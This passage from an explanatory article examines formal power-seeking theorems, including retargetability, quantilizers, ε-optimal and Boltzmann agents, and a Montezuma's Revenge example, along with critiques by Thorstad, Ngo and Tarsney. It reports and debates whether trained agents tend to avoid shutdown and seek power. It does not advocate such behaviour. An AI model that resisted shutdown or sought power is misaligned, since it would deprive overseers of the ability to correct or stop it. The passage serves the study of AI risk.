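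A quantilizer with another base distribution may behave differently. Suppose the base distribution picks death 90% of the time and each of the other outcomes 5% of the time, and the agent draws from the top half. It then dies with probability 100%, 90% or 80%, depending on whether death has the highest, middle or lowest utility. It favours death in all six orders, so it isn't retargetable towards survival. A designer could use the same method to make an agent accept shutdown under a wide range of goals, if a trusted base distribution already accepted it. (This example is not from the paper, and neither are the calculations for ε-optimal agents that follow.)

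### Rules that are only ε-optimal

The theorem doesn't cover every ε-optimal agent, because such an agent could give up as much as ε in expected utility to choose death more often. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0 and an ε below 2.5, the agent must still pick the best outcome more than half the time, so it still favours survival in four orders and death in two. With ε = 3, it can choose death 60% of the time when death is worth 5, and then it favours death in four orders and survival in two.

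However small ε is, some utility functions have two top outcomes whose utilities differ by less than ε. For example, when ε = 0.02, the three outcomes could have utilities 10, 9.99 and 0. These utilities can be assigned to the outcomes in six ways, and an ε-optimal agent can favour death in the four where death gets 10 or 9.99. The claim that at least half of every orbit favours survival therefore holds for exactly optimal agents but can fail for any ε above zero.

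The share of goals that favour survival changes more gradually as ε grows. Suppose the three utilities are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. An optimal agent favours death for a third of these goals. An agent with ε = 0.01 can favour death for at most 35.3% of them, and that maximum doesn't reach half until ε is about 0.08. So a designer who wants to know what happens for most goals can tolerate a small ε, even though the theorem fails for some orbits.

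The same distinction matters for training that stops after a limited time. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that if a sequence of decision rules approaches a rule with the tendency, then under mild conditions all the rules from some point on have it too. If so, value iteration, a standard algorithm that approaches an optimal policy step by step, would tend to produce power-seeking policies after finitely many steps. The conjecture is easy to prove for a single orbit without ties, because the orbit has finitely many members and each eventually favours the same set as in the limit. To cover all orbits at once, the conditions would have to exclude a sequence of rules that pick death whenever it is within a margin of the best outcome, with the margin shrinking at each step. These rules approach an optimal one, but at every step there are utility functions whose top two outcomes are within the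 margin of each other.

### What the generality costs

An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two-thirds of the time under every utility function, so it favours survival in all six orders. Turner and Tadepalli note that this agent is trivially retargetable. An agent that tries to minimise utility also meets the condition. It dies only when death has utility 0, so it favours survival in four of the six orders.

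When either agent survives, it is not because survival helps it achieve its goal. The theorem therefore describes a tendency across goals, not an incentive, and the number of goals for which an agent favours survival doesn't measure how much it would gain from surviving. At temperatures above about 10.4, a Boltzmann agent favours survival in all six orders, including the two where death has the highest utility, because more outcomes involve survival. By this count, an agent whose choices depend less on its utilities has a stronger tendency to survive.

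The theorem also doesn't predict what one agent with one goal will do. If death is worth 10, an optimal agent dies every time, regardless of the other five orders. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats power-seeking as an established result in simple settings, but it too describes the theorem as being about tendencies across goals, not about any fixed agent.

Even the random agent needs some competence, because it has to bring about the outcome it randomly picks. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. Their theorem replaces the assumption that the agent chooses the best outcome with the assumption that the designer can redirect the agent to other outcomes by changing its goal. The new assumption can also be false for a poorly trained agent.

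### Whether better training strengthens the tendency

Turner and Tadepalli argue that more capable training methods will usually be more retargetable. The designer retargets training by changing the reward function, and the outcome is the trained agent's behaviour. The argument applies even if the agent doesn't pursue reward, as long as different reward functions produce different behaviour.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects items such as keys and swords. DQN, an early deep learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, whatever value the designer gives each item, so changing the rewards can't redirect it to other rooms. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. If it stays in the first room because the key is worth more, the designer can swap the two values and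 it will leave to get the sword. An algorithm that can explore the whole level has even more outcomes to choose from. Turner and Tadepalli expect this pattern to continue, because a useful training method has to work for many different tasks. They conclude that sufficiently advanced training would, for most reward functions, produce agents that seek power in the real world.

Whether an agent tends to survive depends on how far ahead it plans, and a very short-sighted agent could tend to die instead. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down the ladder. If the agent takes the move with the highest immediate reward, it will usually die, because at least four times as many reward functions favour the other moves as favour climbing down. If the agent can plan for what it will see 1,000 steps later, most reward functions favour staying alive, because a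 living player can reach far more screens.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that extending the conclusions from these games to advanced agents goes well beyond the formal results and needs a separate argument. Turner and Tadepalli themselves say they are speculating when they suggest that different rewards would give a highly capable agent different internal goals. Their argument also leaves out how retargetability can help the designer, since a method that can train an agent to reach more outcomes can also train it to reach the harmless ones if the designer knows which rewards to use.

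Turner came to agree with Ngo's criticism of the original theorem. In May 2023, he also added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his post about the results for optimal policies. He wrote that the post was correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", and that the work on retargetability treated reward functions more realistically.

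### Whether counting goals is informative

The counting argument gives every member of an orbit equal weight, but designers don't choose reward functions at random. Thorstad imagines an agent that can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning the moral values of these acts favour a harmful one, but this is no reason to expect a moderately decent agent to harm her. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

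Thorstad also points out that the count depends on how we divide up the outcomes. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If a sensible agent would value all these states about equally and treat Dreamland much like shutdown, then the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, and the original argument about shutdown is no longer convincing. If the agent would instead prefer Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make it harmless.

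The Pac-Man example has the same weakness. If the game had three closing screens for a dead player and we counted each as an outcome, the player would be dead in three of the five outcomes. If each outcome had a different utility, an optimal agent would die in three-fifths of the possible orderings of those utilities, even though only the closing screens had changed.

Even if most goals favour keeping options open, this doesn't show how far an agent would go to keep them open. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To support the fear that AI will permanently disempower humanity, the theorems would have to show that agents would go that far to gain power.

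Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a partial defence of counting. He treats all reassignments of utilities as equally likely to represent complete ignorance about an agent's final goals, so the count is a starting estimate that we should revise once we know how developers trained the agent. His results assume that the agent maximises expected utility, so they don't cover imperfect agents. He also proves that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals, though he thinks predictions of power-seeking are more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.
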